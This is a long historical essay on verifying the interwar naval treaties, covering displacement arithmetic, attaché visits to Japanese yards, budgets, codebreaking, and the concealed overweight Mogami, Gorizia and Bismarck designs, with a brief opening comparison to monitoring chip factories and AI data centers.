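# The visibility of battleship construction, Japan's concealment of the Yamato class, and the monitoring of chip factories and AI data centers

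## What did the naval treaties limit, and how was compliance to be checked?

Battleships were the largest gun-armed warships of the early twentieth century and among the most expensive things a state could build. Between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers limited them by treaty. None of the treaties gave a party the right to inspect another's ships or yards, so governments relied on official declarations, published budgets, the press and naval attachés (officers posted to embassies who reported, mostly openly, on the host country's navy). In 1937 Japan, no longer bound by the treaties, began building the two battleships of the Yamato class. They were the largest ever completed, and Japan kept their size and guns secret. People who now propose international agreements on artificial intelligence face a related problem with the factories that make advanced chips and the large data centers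 where companies train and run AI models. An outsider may easily confirm that such a site exists but still have trouble finding out what it can do.

### The limits of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into a naval building race that none of them wanted to pay for. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study by the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attributes the naval treaties largely to this concern about cost: Britain had just financed a ruinous war, Japan seemed to lack the resources to compete, and the Americans could have outbuilt both but considered the expense a waste. On 6 February 1922 the three states, with France and Italy, signed the Washington Treaty. The full text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of Foreign Relations of the United States,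 the American government's published diplomatic papers.

The treaty mainly limited capital ships, a class that includes battleships and the faster battlecruisers. For ships still to be built, it defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre (the width of the bore). Article V banned new capital ships above 35,000 tons, and Article VI banned any "gun with a calibre in excess of 16 inches". Article IV capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. This allowed fifteen ships of the maximum size each for the United States and the British Empire, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. Japanese officers came to resent the resulting 5:5:3 ratio among the three largest navies.

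The parties also agreed that, with few exceptions, they would lay down no capital ships until ten years after 12 November 1921, the opening day of the conference. Britain could build two ships immediately, and France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927. After this "building holiday", a new ship could only replace one that was at least twenty years old.

Some limits were much harder to check than others. A foreign government could detect a breach of the holiday just by learning that a prohibited battleship keel had been laid, but to catch a 38,000-ton ship passing as a 35,000-ton one, it had to know the ship's weight.

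### What "35,000 tons" meant

Navies had measured their ships' weight in different ways, so the negotiators fixed a common measure, standard displacement. This is the weight of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", with ammunition, provisions and stores on board, but "without fuel or reserve feed water" (spare water for the boilers). It is given in long tons of 2,240 pounds.

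A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so a naval architect can work out the weight from the shape of the hull below the waterline:

displacement in long tons ≈ L × B × T × C ÷ 35

Here L is the length at the waterline, B the beam (the hull's width) and T the draught (how deep the hull sits in the water), all in feet. C is the fraction of a rectangular box with those dimensions that the hull fills, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh about one long ton. A hypothetical hull 700 feet long and 105 feet wide, with a draught of 30 feet and a C of 0.55, displaces 34,650 tons, which is within the treaty limit. At a draught of 32 feet, the same hull displaces about 36,960 tons, which exceeds it.

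Draught is the number in that calculation that is hard to measure from outside, because it is under water and changes with every load of oil and shells. Standard displacement excludes fuel, so a warship in service hardly ever floats at it. An observer who read the draught correctly would still have to know how much fuel was in the tanks. Only the builder and the owner could be sure of the treaty figure, and even they had to calculate it.

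### How a battleship was built

Building began when the yard laid the keel, the spine of plates and girders along the bottom of the ship. The yard laid it either on a slipway, a slope down which the hull slides into the water, or in a building dock, a dry dock that the yard floods to float the hull. Workers raised the frames and plating from the keel and installed boilers, engines and part of the armour while the decks above were still open. At launch, the hull usually floated high, without its turrets and most of its upper works. Tugs then brought it to a quay for fitting out, when cranes lowered the heavy guns, their mountings and the remaining armour into place. The ship then went through sea trials before completion.

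The Washington Treaty seems to have allowed about three years for building a battleship, since it let a party lay a keel seventeen years after the old ship's completion for a replacement due at twenty. In practice yards often took longer. The British *Nelson*, one of the two ships that the treaty allowed Britain to build at once, was laid down in December 1922, launched in September 1925 and entered service in 1927. The British laid down the *King George V* on 1 January 1937, the first day after the building holiday ended, launched her in February 1939 and completed her late in 1940. The American *North Carolina* was laid down in October 1937, launched in June 1940 and joined the fleet in April 1941. For these three ships, the hull took somewhat over two years to nearly three, and fitting out took from ten months to about two years.

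The guns came late in construction, so a foreign officer who watched a yard from the first day could have dated the laying of the keel and roughly measured the hull by eye long before any turret was visible.

### What the parties had to tell one another

The Washington Treaty tied its checks to these stages. Part 3 of Chapter II required each power to "communicate promptly" to the others the names of the ships to be replaced, the date the government authorized the replacements, the date each keel was laid, each new ship's displacement and main dimensions, and the same figures again at completion, with the completion date. The dimensions were "length at waterline, extreme beam at or below waterline, mean draft at standard displacement", which are the L, B and T in the calculation above, so a foreign naval architect could at least test whether the declared weight fitted the declared hull.

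Guns were not on the list, so although each party had promised to mount none larger than 16 inches, it did not have to tell the others what it was mounting. The parties could also add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each old battleship, and this work was not on the list either.

On 22 April 1930, the same five powers signed a second treaty in London, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces. The parties prolonged the holiday by giving up their rights "to lay down the keels of capital ship replacement tonnage" from 1931 to 1936, except for tonnage that France and Italy already had in hand. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Within a month of laying down a smaller warship, each party was to report its keel date, displacement and dimensions,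 and now also the calibre of its largest gun. Article 21 let the three raise their tonnage in these smaller classes if building by an outside power materially affected their security. A later version of this clause mattered more six years later.

The third treaty, dated 25 March 1936, came out of another London conference. Only the United States, France, and Britain with several of its dominions signed it, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The treaty kept the limit of 35,000 tons and lowered the largest gun to 14 inches. The gun limit would go back to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to the lower limit by 1 April 1937, and it did.

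The parties to the 1936 treaty gave up the ceilings on total tonnage. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the old limits and ratios. Davis, who had led the American delegation, called the omission regrettable. It also made the treaty harder to verify, because a ceiling on a fleet, and still more a ban on new keels, could be policed largely by counting hulls. The remaining limits on battleships covered the weight and gun calibre of each ship, which are harder for an outside observer to establish than the number of ships.

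In exchange, the parties promised far more information. Within the first four months of each year every party had to send the others its building programme, with the number of ships in each class and the calibre of each ship's largest gun. "Not less than four months before the date of the laying of the keel" it had to follow with particulars of each ship:

- name, class, standard displacement, waterline length, beam and draught;
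- designed horsepower and speed, with the type of machinery and fuel;
- the number and calibre of all guns of 3 inches and above, the approximate number of smaller ones, torpedo tubes, minelaying equipment and aircraft.

The list did not include armour, which made up a large part of a battleship's weight. If the designers changed anything important before the keel was laid, the four months began again. The parties had to report the actual figures within a month of completion. Every January, they also had to report any important alterations to ships, whether under construction or finished. The recipients had to keep the data "confidential until published by the High Contracting Party supplying it", so the public and the press could not check them before then.

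A more detailed declaration is harder to fake, because a false tonnage has to agree with the stated length, beam and draught, and those have to agree with the power needed to drive the hull at the stated speed. But a government with competent designers could still produce a consistent set of false numbers, and the treaty provided no way to check them against the actual ship.

Notice of this kind was the usual method at the time. According to the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation study, Greece and Turkey in 1930, and Turkey and the Soviet Union in 1931, agreed simply to warn each other six months before laying down or ordering a new warship. The British Admiralty, according to the same study, wanted the 1935 naval agreement with Germany partly to get concrete information about German building. Declarations were useful in themselves to navies planning years ahead. In January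 1936, the delegations still at the London conference voted unanimously that exchange of information was "an essential feature" of any naval limitation, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive.

### What the texts left out

None of the three treaties contains an article on inspection. No party could send officers into another's yard, measure a hull in dock, read the draught marks of a finished ship or ask to see a gun. The treaties set up no commission to receive and compare the declarations, and no procedure for a party that thought another was lying. Even the Washington Treaty's rules for scrapping provide for no foreign witness. They list eight groups of equipment, from the guns and turrets to the wireless sets, that a navy must take ashore or destroy before a ship counts as disarmed, and they set how many months the work may take.

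A suspicious government had political remedies. Under the Washington Treaty it could call a conference if a "change of circumstances" affected its security, or give two years' notice and leave. The 1936 treaty added the escalator clause, Article 25, which applied when a ship over the limits was "authorised, constructed or acquired by a Power not a party to the present Treaty". A party could then exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required, after notifying the others of its reasons and consulting them for three months. The parties used the clause in 1938.

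The treaty required only its parties to declare tonnages and keel dates, but the ships that would trigger Article 25 belonged to states outside the treaty. The article also set no standard of proof, so each government judged for itself whether a foreign battleship was over the limit and what evidence was sufficient. In the early Cold War, sceptics of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, cited the naval treaties as a reason to insist on tight enforcement.

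### Japan's departure

Japan's Privy Council, which advised the emperor, passed its resolution on ending the Washington Treaty on 19 December 1934 (JACAR, *Abolition notification of the Naval arms limitation treaty signed in Washington*, 1934). The notice reached Washington on 29 December, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest date it allowed, and Hull announced it the same day (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934). Under Article XXIII, one power's notice ended the treaty for all five. In its formal letter, Japan declared that the treaty would "cease to be in force after the 31st December, 1936" (reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge*, 1935). Saito explained in an accompanying note that Japan wanted an end to the ratio system and had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the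 Secretary of State*).

At the London conference a year later, the Japanese delegation proposed a "common upper limit", one ceiling for all the navies. The Americans replied that equal fleets would not bring equal security, because they would leave the countries that were easier to defend stronger than the others, according to the cable *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. Japan withdrew on 15 January 1936. Italy, then under League of Nations sanctions, said on 27 February that it would not sign either, according to a chronology on ibiblio, an online library.

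The Washington and 1930 London limits on battleships lapsed together on 31 December 1936. From the next day Japan had no tonnage or gun limits and no duty to tell anyone when it laid a keel, so the *Yamato*, begun in November 1937, broke no treaty binding on Japan. Japan could have joined the 1936 treaty under Article 31 but never did. A state that joined after the treaty came into force had one month to report the full particulars, including guns, of every major warship it had under construction.

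## What could attachés and the press learn from a shipyard?

Governments had no right of inspection, so each had to find out for itself what its rivals were building. Capital ships were among the harder weapons to hide, partly because few yards could build them. In Japan, the navy's largest yards were at Kure and Yokosuka, and Mitsubishi built the second ship of the Yamato class at its private yard in Nagasaki. An observer could rule out other busy yards. Sasebo was a major naval base, but in 1937 its dockyard superintendent told American visitors that it could build cruisers of up to 5,500 tons, and the Americans had known for years that it specialised in destroyers.

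The hull also stayed in one place for a long time. The New York Navy Yard in Brooklyn spent more than two and a half years on the hull of the *North Carolina*, so anyone who wanted to follow the work knew where to look. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *North Carolina III (BB-55)*, the ship attracted so much attention during fitting out and trials that it was nicknamed "Showboat".

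### The attachés and the Sasebo visits

The United States regarded Japan as a primary rival after 1918 and concentrated its intelligence work there. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke 2016), a University of Calgary master's thesis, describes what that work produced, drawing largely on reports American attachés sent home from Tokyo. Nine naval attachés served there between the wars. Officers typically spent several tours in Japan learning the language before becoming attachés, but they had no special training in spotting subtle changes in naval technology or doctrine.

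In the 1920s an attaché could learn a good deal by writing to Japan's Navy Ministry, which answered questions about the number of its aircraft and air stations in full. Early in 1925 one attaché thought a reply was evasive because the ministry had written that its number of reserve airmen was "difficult to express" in figures. He asked for a meeting, where a slightly embarrassed Japanese officer explained that the navy had none. The officer also expressed interest in exchanging photographs of all the ships and aircraft then in service.

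Attachés could also tour the navy yards. The American attaché who visited Sasebo on 19 December 1923 reported a "cordial degree of frankness". An ordnance specialist there talked so freely that the attaché suspected a "clever ruse". He especially doubted the officer's remark that Japanese cruisers and destroyers carried at least one spare torpedo for each tube. Japanese ships did carry spare torpedoes, and the navy's plans for fighting at night relied on them, but the attaché had no way to confirm the remark. The identification handbook that the US Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI) produced during the Second World War still left the spares out for almost every Japanese ship.

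He had the opposite trouble with the *Yubari*, a new light cruiser that he saw clearly at Sasebo in the same year. He sketched it, wrote a long description and called it "a very odd looking craft". He knew from the naval budget that it was an experiment, but he could not find out what the experiment was. He wrongly guessed that the ship was mainly a minelayer and that its strange outline was meant to confuse enemy rangefinders. The designers were trying to fit the speed, range and armament of a larger cruiser into a hull of little more than half the weight.

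The tours continued through the decade, but some showed more than others. In April 1925 the officer in charge seemed to have orders to keep the visit short, and he refused requests to see the submarines under construction and the aircraft repair shop. But the 1926 visit produced a detailed description of the yard's layout, and in 1927 the attaché saw every ship under construction and estimated the sizes of the dry docks. He rated Sasebo a "first class navy yard" but ranked it below Kure and Yokosuka as an industrial plant. After an equally thorough tour in 1928, he wrote only that little had changed.

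The next three visits yielded technical details that a distant observer could not have obtained:

- In May 1929 the visitors saw boilers for new destroyers, and an engineering officer gave them the technical characteristics. They also came close enough to the new heavy cruiser *Haguro* to correct mistakes in the American drawings of its class.
- In May 1930 the attaché questioned a man working on a destroyer's propellers. The Japanese officer escorting him volunteered that the pitch was three metres, and the attaché confirmed it by looking. He also saw one of the new Fubuki-class destroyers, then the most advanced in the world, at close range.
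- In February 1931 a naval constructor told the Americans that the navy did not yet trust electric welding enough to adopt it for warships. Their escort described how Japanese submarines carried their torpedo tubes, and the attaché checked this against the submarine *I-66*.

On all three visits someone told the attaché something, and sometimes he could then check it against the object. This was as close as the interwar navies came to inspection, and it depended entirely on the host's goodwill.

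The next visit came almost five years later, in 1936. By then officers who opposed arms limitation controlled the Japanese navy's policy, and Japan had given notice that it was leaving the Washington Treaty. The Americans got into some of the Sasebo workshops only after protesting to the yard's commander. They saw the aircraft carrier *Akagi* in dry dock for a major reconstruction, but otherwise the attaché judged that he had been given "no information of any value".

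Before the next visit he drew up a list of what ONI needed to know about the base, including the layout of its buildings and docks, its defences, road maps and possible landing beaches. He marked almost every item "incomplete". ONI had no map of the city and base, only rough sketches from the early 1920s, and its only photographs were three panoramas of the harbour from 1908. The open years had produced many observations of individual ships and machines, but apparently nobody had assembled them into a lasting record of the site.

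In May 1937 the Japanese refused to show the American visitors the building ways or the dry dock. From a launch crossing the harbour, and from elsewhere in the yard, the visitors saw three submarines, the rebuilt battleship *Kongo*, a heavy cruiser that the attaché thought was the *Myoko*, and large numbers of spare guns and turrets. They saw the ships only from a distance and could report nothing specific about them. The attaché wrote that he had met "similar restrictions" at every establishment doing navy work. At Kure and Nagasaki, where the Yamato-class ships were about to be built, Japan soon admitted no foreign naval officers.

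A visit could also mislead. In March 1937 the attaché and his assistant inspected the navy's main torpedo school and asked whether Japan was considering a torpedo larger than the standard 21 inches in diameter. Their hosts answered that such a weapon would be too cumbersome for destroyers and hurried them over to a 21-inch one. Japanese warships had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the 1920s, and a new long-range model had entered service in 1935. Nobody could check the answer by looking across the harbour, because a torpedo fits inside a shed. Pyke argues that the Americans believed it because it agreed with what they already thought of Japanese technology. ONI did not acknowledge the larger torpedo until April 1943.

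### The naval budgets

The Japanese navy needed money from the Diet, Japan's parliament, so foreign observers could learn from the published budgets what the navy planned to build before there was anything to see in a yard. The 1924 budget listed 7.7 million yen for converting two unfinished capital ship hulls, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, into aircraft carriers. The budgets could also reveal broad changes in equipment. In 1927 the American military attaché noticed a request for three million yen to put seaplanes on all of the navy's cruisers, battlecruisers and battleships.

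In January 1937, between the two unsatisfactory visits to Sasebo, the Americans used the naval budgets alone to list the Japanese ships built, under construction and authorized. Pyke found the list almost entirely correct. This is probably the best evidence that an outsider could count a navy from public documents, and it shows that losing access to the yards had little effect on the count.

The Americans also used budgets and other open sources to detect the laying down of the aircraft carrier *Shokaku* in the late 1930s, when Japanese security was much tighter. Pyke's source for this is a June 1939 report on launchings, so they may have learned of it well after work began. The information would still have been useful to a navy planning its own programme, because a large carrier took a long time to fit out after launch.

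The attachés did not fully trust the budgets. In February 1938 the American attaché suggested that the Diet's proceedings were being censored. Members discussed many naval matters in closed session, the official record of the open sessions came out late, and he found the press accounts "even more obscure" than the usual vague statements. His suspicion was reasonable but mostly mistaken, since the figures Japan disclosed between the wars were almost always true. The main exception was the Yamato class, whose cost the navy hid by budgeting for destroyers it never meant to build. The Americans also lost firm knowledge of the building programmes that ran into the Pacific War.

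A budget line could reveal that a ship existed, its type and roughly when the navy wanted it, but not the thickness of its armour or the calibre of its guns. An unusually large ship was unusually expensive, however, so a government that published honest totals could not easily enlarge a battleship without asking for more money or disguising where the money went.

### Newspapers, annuals and informants

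Much of the remaining information was in print. American officers regularly translated Japanese naval writers, from whom they learned more about Japanese thinking than about Japanese ships. One writer, translated in February 1940, argued that the official five-to-three American advantage was really five to four because so many American warships were obsolescent.

Accidents were harder to keep out of the newspapers than designs. When the new torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm in March 1934, the accident became so well known that foreign writers discussed the ship's top-heaviness in detail. Many foreign observers concluded that the whole Japanese navy had the same defect. The accident did reveal a weakness, but foreigners who had heard about it were slower to notice that the navy then strengthened many of its lighter ships.

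Reference annuals such as *Jane's Fighting Ships* collected details of the world's warships in one volume. Their editors had no more access to a closed yard than an attaché did, and for a ship that no outsider had measured, they largely depended on the figures its owner released. Even well-informed authors made mistakes with published material. In 1941 the American naval writer Puleston wrote that some Japanese destroyers had 5.5-inch guns, apparently confusing them with light cruisers. He also admitted that the fleet's technical characteristics had been very difficult to learn after 1936.

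Hector Bywater, a naval correspondent for the *Baltimore Sun* and London's *Daily Telegraph*, had spied on the German navy for Britain between 1908 and 1918, according to HistoryNet. A government worried about espionage therefore had some reason to be wary of reporters near its dockyards.

Informants could be worse than no source. Several reports that the Americans considered reliable described large Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with eight 11-inch guns. One British report relied on an informant at the Yokosuka dockyard and included a sketch. Japan had not built or even designed such ships. Pyke writes that the United States ordered six large cruisers of the Alaska class in response to such intelligence, and that Japan ordered six of its own to match when it learned of the American ships. Japan never laid any of its six down. Watching yards and reading budgets was a good way to count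 real ships, but when Japan closed its yards, false reports also became harder to disprove.

### Ships at anchor and at sea

Once a ship left the yard, foreign officers had more chances to see it. In April 1927 an American intelligence officer photographed a distant Japanese fleet at anchor in Qingdao, China, and noted which ships seemed to carry aircraft. Dozens of similar reports over the next few years contradicted one another about which ones did. During the Japanese manoeuvres of 1927, American destroyers steamed into the fleet's path to see more. When they neared the *Akagi*, its escorts laid a smokescreen to hide the flying.

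Formal naval reviews brought the attachés much closer to the ships. At the review in the autumn of 1936, the American attaché thought that if the Japanese destroyers and submarines were as powerful as they appeared, "we should beware", though bad weather hid most of the details. He was unexpectedly transferred to a Takao-class heavy cruiser for the return trip, and the one feature he recorded was its enormous superstructure, which made a much larger target than that of an American cruiser. Any passenger could see the size of a superstructure, but not how well the guns and torpedoes performed. The British attaché in Tokyo had complained the year before that he had "no knowledge of the weapon efficiency" of the Japanese fleet.

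### Radio interception

American radio monitors were also plotting the Japanese fleet's annual manoeuvres as early as 1927, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2009). The fullest account of this work is Safford's *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States* (1952). Safford, a naval officer, had led the US Navy's codebreaking unit for much of the period and was proud of its record.

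The Navy set up the unit in 1924 with one officer and four civilians. It had a head start because a team from the FBI, ONI and the New York police had opened the safe of the Japanese consul general in New York in about 1922, found a naval code and photographed it page by page. The Japanese navy used that code until the end of 1930. The Americans then solved its replacement without a stolen copy.

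In 1936 they intercepted a message in the new code about the trials of the *Nagato*, one of the two largest battleships that Japan had kept under the Washington Treaty. The ship had just been modernised, and the message gave its speed as more than 26 knots. The US Navy had believed that ships of this class could make only 23½ knots and was planning its own new battleships for 24. Safford writes that the news alarmed the leaders of the Navy Department. The General Board, senior officers who advised on ship characteristics, raised the required speed of the *North Carolina* and its sister ship *Washington* to 27 knots, and that of later battleships to 28.

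Pyke gives the *Nagato*'s speed after modernisation as 25 knots, down from 26.7 before. His figure differs from Safford's, but both are well above the old American estimate, which the Americans corrected after a single radio message. If Pyke is right about the original speed, the Americans had underrated the class for years, while Japanese officers showed attachés around their yards and the ships took part in public manoeuvres.

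A faster ship needs a slimmer hull towards the ends, which leaves less room for protection. In September 1942 a Japanese submarine torpedoed the *North Carolina* abreast of its forward turret, where the torpedo protection had one bulkhead fewer than amidships. The Bureau of Ships' *U.S.S. North Carolina (BB55) Torpedo Damage* (1949) attributes this thinner protection to the ship's speed characteristics. A navy's estimate of a rival's speed could therefore affect how well its own sailors were protected.

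Interception gave the Americans a measured performance figure from the Japanese navy itself, which a visitor to a yard could hardly get. But Safford records that the unit never learned the tonnage, speed or gun calibre of the Yamato class, because the Japanese never transmitted them by radio.

### Working out the weight

To estimate a foreign ship's standard displacement, an outsider multiplied the hull's length, beam and draught by its fullness and divided by 35. The *North Carolina* is a convenient example because the Americans designed it to the treaty limit. It was about 715 feet long at the waterline, and the Naval History and Heritage Command gives its beam as 108 feet 4 inches, its draught as 26 feet 8 inches and its displacement as 35,000 tons. A box of those dimensions would displace about 59,000 tons. For the official figures to agree, the hull must fill a little over 59 percent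 of the box:

715 × 108.33 × 26.67 × 0.593 ÷ 35 ≈ 35,000 tons

The designers knew the hull's fullness exactly, but a foreign officer had to estimate it from similar ships. For the same length, beam and draught, a fullness of 0.55 gives a displacement of about 32,500 tons, while 0.65 gives about 38,400.

The draught is at least as troublesome. If the fullness stays the same, one extra foot adds 715 × 108.33 × 0.593 ÷ 35, or about 1,310 tons. The real figure is higher because a hull is wider near the waterline than at the bottom. According to the Bureau of Ships, the *North Carolina* drew 32 feet 6 inches forward and 34 feet 8 inches aft just before the torpedo hit in 1942, and displaced 45,280 tons. Her average draught was nearly seven feet deeper than at the treaty figure, and she displaced 10,280 tons more, which is roughly 1,490 tons for each extra foot. An observer who misjudged the draught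 by one foot would be wrong by about 4 percent of the treaty limit.

A navy that wanted to exceed the limit could spread the excess over all three dimensions. Making the *North Carolina* 3 percent larger each way would add about 21 feet to its length, a little over 3 feet to its beam and less than 10 inches to its draught. The ship would then displace about 38,200 tons, 9 percent over the limit, and an observer across a harbour would probably not notice the difference.

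American intelligence on Japan's older battleships fits this arithmetic. Between the mid-1920s and the mid-1930s, Japan modernised these ships with torpedo bulges along the sides, oil-fired boilers, thicker armour and tall new superstructures. Pyke found that the Americans followed most of these changes accurately, but missed the Kongo class's increase in speed from 26 to 30 knots and underestimated the modernised ships' displacement by several thousand tons.

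## Did watching the yards expose ships that broke the limits?

In the 1930s, Japan, Italy and Germany put ships to sea that were heavier than other governments had been led to believe. Foreign officers saw these ships, some of them many times, but usually learned the real tonnage years later, and seldom by watching the shipyards.

### The rebuilt Japanese battleships

The Americans underestimated the modernised Japanese battleships by several thousand tons, even though these were old ships that every navy knew. The Washington Treaty did not require its parties to report such rebuilding, so observers had no declared figure to check. They had to guess from the changed outline how much weight the yard had added. Torpedo bulges made this harder by widening the hull. A wider hull carries more weight at the same draught, so a much heavier ship may not sit noticeably lower in the water.

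A gain in speed was even harder to see, because it came largely from machinery inside the hull. The attaché who saw the rebuilt *Kongo* at Sasebo in 1937 could not tell that she was now four knots faster. According to Pyke, ONI's wartime handbook still gave the wrong speed, although the *Kongo* and her three sisters were the most active Japanese capital ships of the war.

Under the 1930 London treaty, Japan had disarmed one of those sisters, the *Hiei*, and turned her into a training ship. In April 1940 the attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan had rearmed her, bringing her "up to the standard of the other sisters", and that she might exceed 27 knots. He was right about the rearmament but underestimated her speed. By then no treaty forbade the work. A year later the naval writer Puleston still thought it "very doubtful" that Japan could have restored her full strength.

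### The Mogami class

Under the 1930 treaty, a light cruiser could carry guns of up to 6.1 inches and a heavy cruiser guns of up to 8 inches, and neither could exceed 10,000 tons. Japan had already used up its heavy cruiser tonnage, so it announced four light cruisers, the Mogami class, each of 8,500 tons with fifteen 6.1-inch guns.

The Navy General Staff, which set the requirements, secretly asked for ships that could quickly exchange their 6.1-inch guns for 8-inch ones if Japan left the treaties, and that otherwise nearly matched a 10,000-ton heavy cruiser. The naval architects tried to save weight by welding much of the hull, but their design still came to 9,500 tons, about 1,000 over the requirement. Pyke puts the completed *Mogami* at 11,169 tons. That is her "normal" displacement, which usually includes part of the fuel, so it is not strictly comparable with the announced 8,500. Her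 standard displacement was probably between 9,500 and 11,169 tons.

Some of the excess was accidental. The experimental *Yubari*, which had puzzled the American attaché in 1923, came out 419 tons overweight, almost 14 percent of her displacement, and every later Japanese cruiser design between the wars was also overweight. All the Washington powers had difficulty fitting a good cruiser into 10,000 tons, but the Japanese had the most.

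The public clues came from failures at sea. The *Tomozuru*, which capsized in 1934, was well over her designed weight and could not recover from a roll of 40 to 45 degrees. During the *Mogami*'s trials, which began in March 1935, plates near the propellers worked loose, fuel tanks ruptured, many welds failed, and the hull bent enough to interfere with the turning of two turrets. On 26 September 1935 a typhoon caught the Japanese Fourth Fleet on exercise and badly damaged many ships, including two of the Mogami class. Fubuki-class destroyers rolled up to 70 degrees, and one of them, the *Yugiri*, lost her bow forward of the bridge.

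Naval investigators concluded that many of the lighter ships were structurally suspect. The yards replaced almost all of the Mogami class's welded joints with rivets, and this reconstruction brought the ships to just under 13,000 tons.

These failures should have made a foreign naval architect suspicious of the announced tonnage, because a hull that is too weak or top-heavy for its size may be carrying more guns and machinery than its displacement allows. But the failures also fitted a simpler explanation, that the Japanese were bad at designing ships, and most American observers accepted it. The popular writer Fletcher Pratt believed that nobody could repair the welded hulls and that the Japanese navy was removing turrets to save the ships. In 1940 contributors to the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* were still debating how many turrets it had removed.

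The Japanese navy had fitted ten 8-inch guns to each ship. In April 1940 the American attaché reported this correctly, and added that the designers had planned the change from the start. Observers had seen two of the ships with their new guns. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report at once because it thought the design could not bear the weight of the new turrets. The bureau was evidently still assuming that the ships were small and fragile, which was no longer true and may never have been. Puleston repeated the figures of 8,500 tons and 6-inch guns in 1941.

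The Americans learned the truth after the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when they photographed the burning wreck of the *Mikuma*, another ship of the class. The photographs alone were enough to estimate the displacement accurately. Pyke thinks the Americans would probably have judged the ships correctly before the war if the first design had been sounder. This seems plausible, since the attaché was right about the guns two years before Midway, but his superiors dismissed his answer because of what they already believed.

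### The Gorizia

The Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* and the other Zara-class ships were subject to the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. *Gorizia*'s standard displacement was 11,683 tons according to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*, and the four ships of the class ranged from 11,326 to 11,712 tons according to Wikipedia's *Zara-class cruiser*. Pyke thinks Italy deliberately broke the limit to get stronger ships. Under the Washington Treaty's definition, a warship of that weight was a capital ship.

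She entered service in 1931, and for five years she could visit foreign ports as a 10,000-ton cruiser. In 1936, by the usual account, she had to go into dock at Gibraltar, a British naval base, and the British measured her there. A ship's weight is much easier to estimate in a dry dock. The dockyard staff read her draught as she enters and, once the water is out, can measure the underwater part of the hull, whose shape they would otherwise have to guess. They still have to allow for the fuel and stores on board. This was in effect an inspection, which no treaty had provided for, and it was possible because an Italian ship needed a British dock.

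### The Bismarck

Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its largest warships to 10,000 tons until June 1935, when Britain accepted a German navy 35 percent the size of the Commonwealth's. Battleship Bismarck Website's *Anglo German Naval Agreement* reproduces the notes they exchanged. A second agreement, of 17 July 1937, bound Germany to the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and required it to give the same kind of advance notice as the 1936 London treaty did.

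In July 1936, the month in which the Hamburg yard laid down the *Bismarck*, Germany told Britain that she would displace 35,000 tons, with a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet. These figures come from an unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, but they agree with a German navy memorandum of 18 February 1938 among the Nuremberg trial documents at Harvard Law School. The memorandum lists the real figures beside the ones given to the British:

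| Ship | Displacement, real | Displacement, notified | Draught, real | Draught, notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst* | 31,300 tons | 26,000 tons | 8.55 m | 7.50 m |
| "F" (*Bismarck*) | 41,700 tons | 35,000 tons | 8.69 m | 7.90 m |

The memorandum has two draughts for each ship but only one length and one beam. The Germans seem to have declared the length and beam truthfully and falsified the draught, the one dimension that is under water. A foreign officer in Hamburg could have measured the hull precisely on the slipway and found that it matched the declared length and beam.

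A naval architect could have checked the declared figures against one another, but they were not absurd. For a ship 241 metres (791 feet) long, they imply a hull that fills about 51 percent of the box around it, compared with 55 percent for the real figures and 59 percent for the *North Carolina*. The declared hull looked slender, which is not surprising in a fast ship.

The notified draught was not shallow enough to account for all the missing tons. The Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* gives the area of the hull at the waterline as 5,740 square metres, so each metre of draught adds roughly 5,800 tons of displacement. Understating the draught by 0.79 metres therefore accounts for only about 4,600 of the 6,700 missing tons. A naval architect would have needed the shape of the hull to notice the discrepancy, and the agreements did not require Germany to supply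 that information.

The shallow draught also had an innocent explanation. The British Director of Naval Construction, who was the Admiralty's chief ship designer, took the broad beam and shallow draught to mean that Germany intended the ship for the Baltic, against the Soviet Union, and some senior officers agreed. The title of Wark's (1983) article on British naval intelligence, *Baltic Myths and Submarine Bogeys*, refers to this idea. Admiral Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, later gave another reason at Nuremberg (Battleship Bismarck Website, *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*). He testified that the mouths of the Elbe, Weser and Jade are shallow, so the navy had deliberately built its battleships broad to reduce their draught.

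By early 1937 some officers in the Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division suspected that Germany was lying and that the *Bismarck* was bigger, deeper and more heavily armed than declared. *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (Maiolo, 1996) examines the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy. After the launch in February 1939, a British diplomat in Hamburg thought the ship was "drawing a good deal more than she should". This was the best clue anyone got from the yard, and it concerned draught, the one dimension the Germans had falsified.

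After the Royal Navy sank the Bismarck in May 1941, a British officer who had watched told the Daily Express (1941) that she looked "nearer 50,000 tons". He was judging a ship at sea with fuel on board, and she did displace about 50,000 tons fully loaded. Proof that she broke the limit came on 27 November 1945, when the Nuremberg prosecutors read the memorandum's figures into the record (reproduced by PHDN, a French history website).

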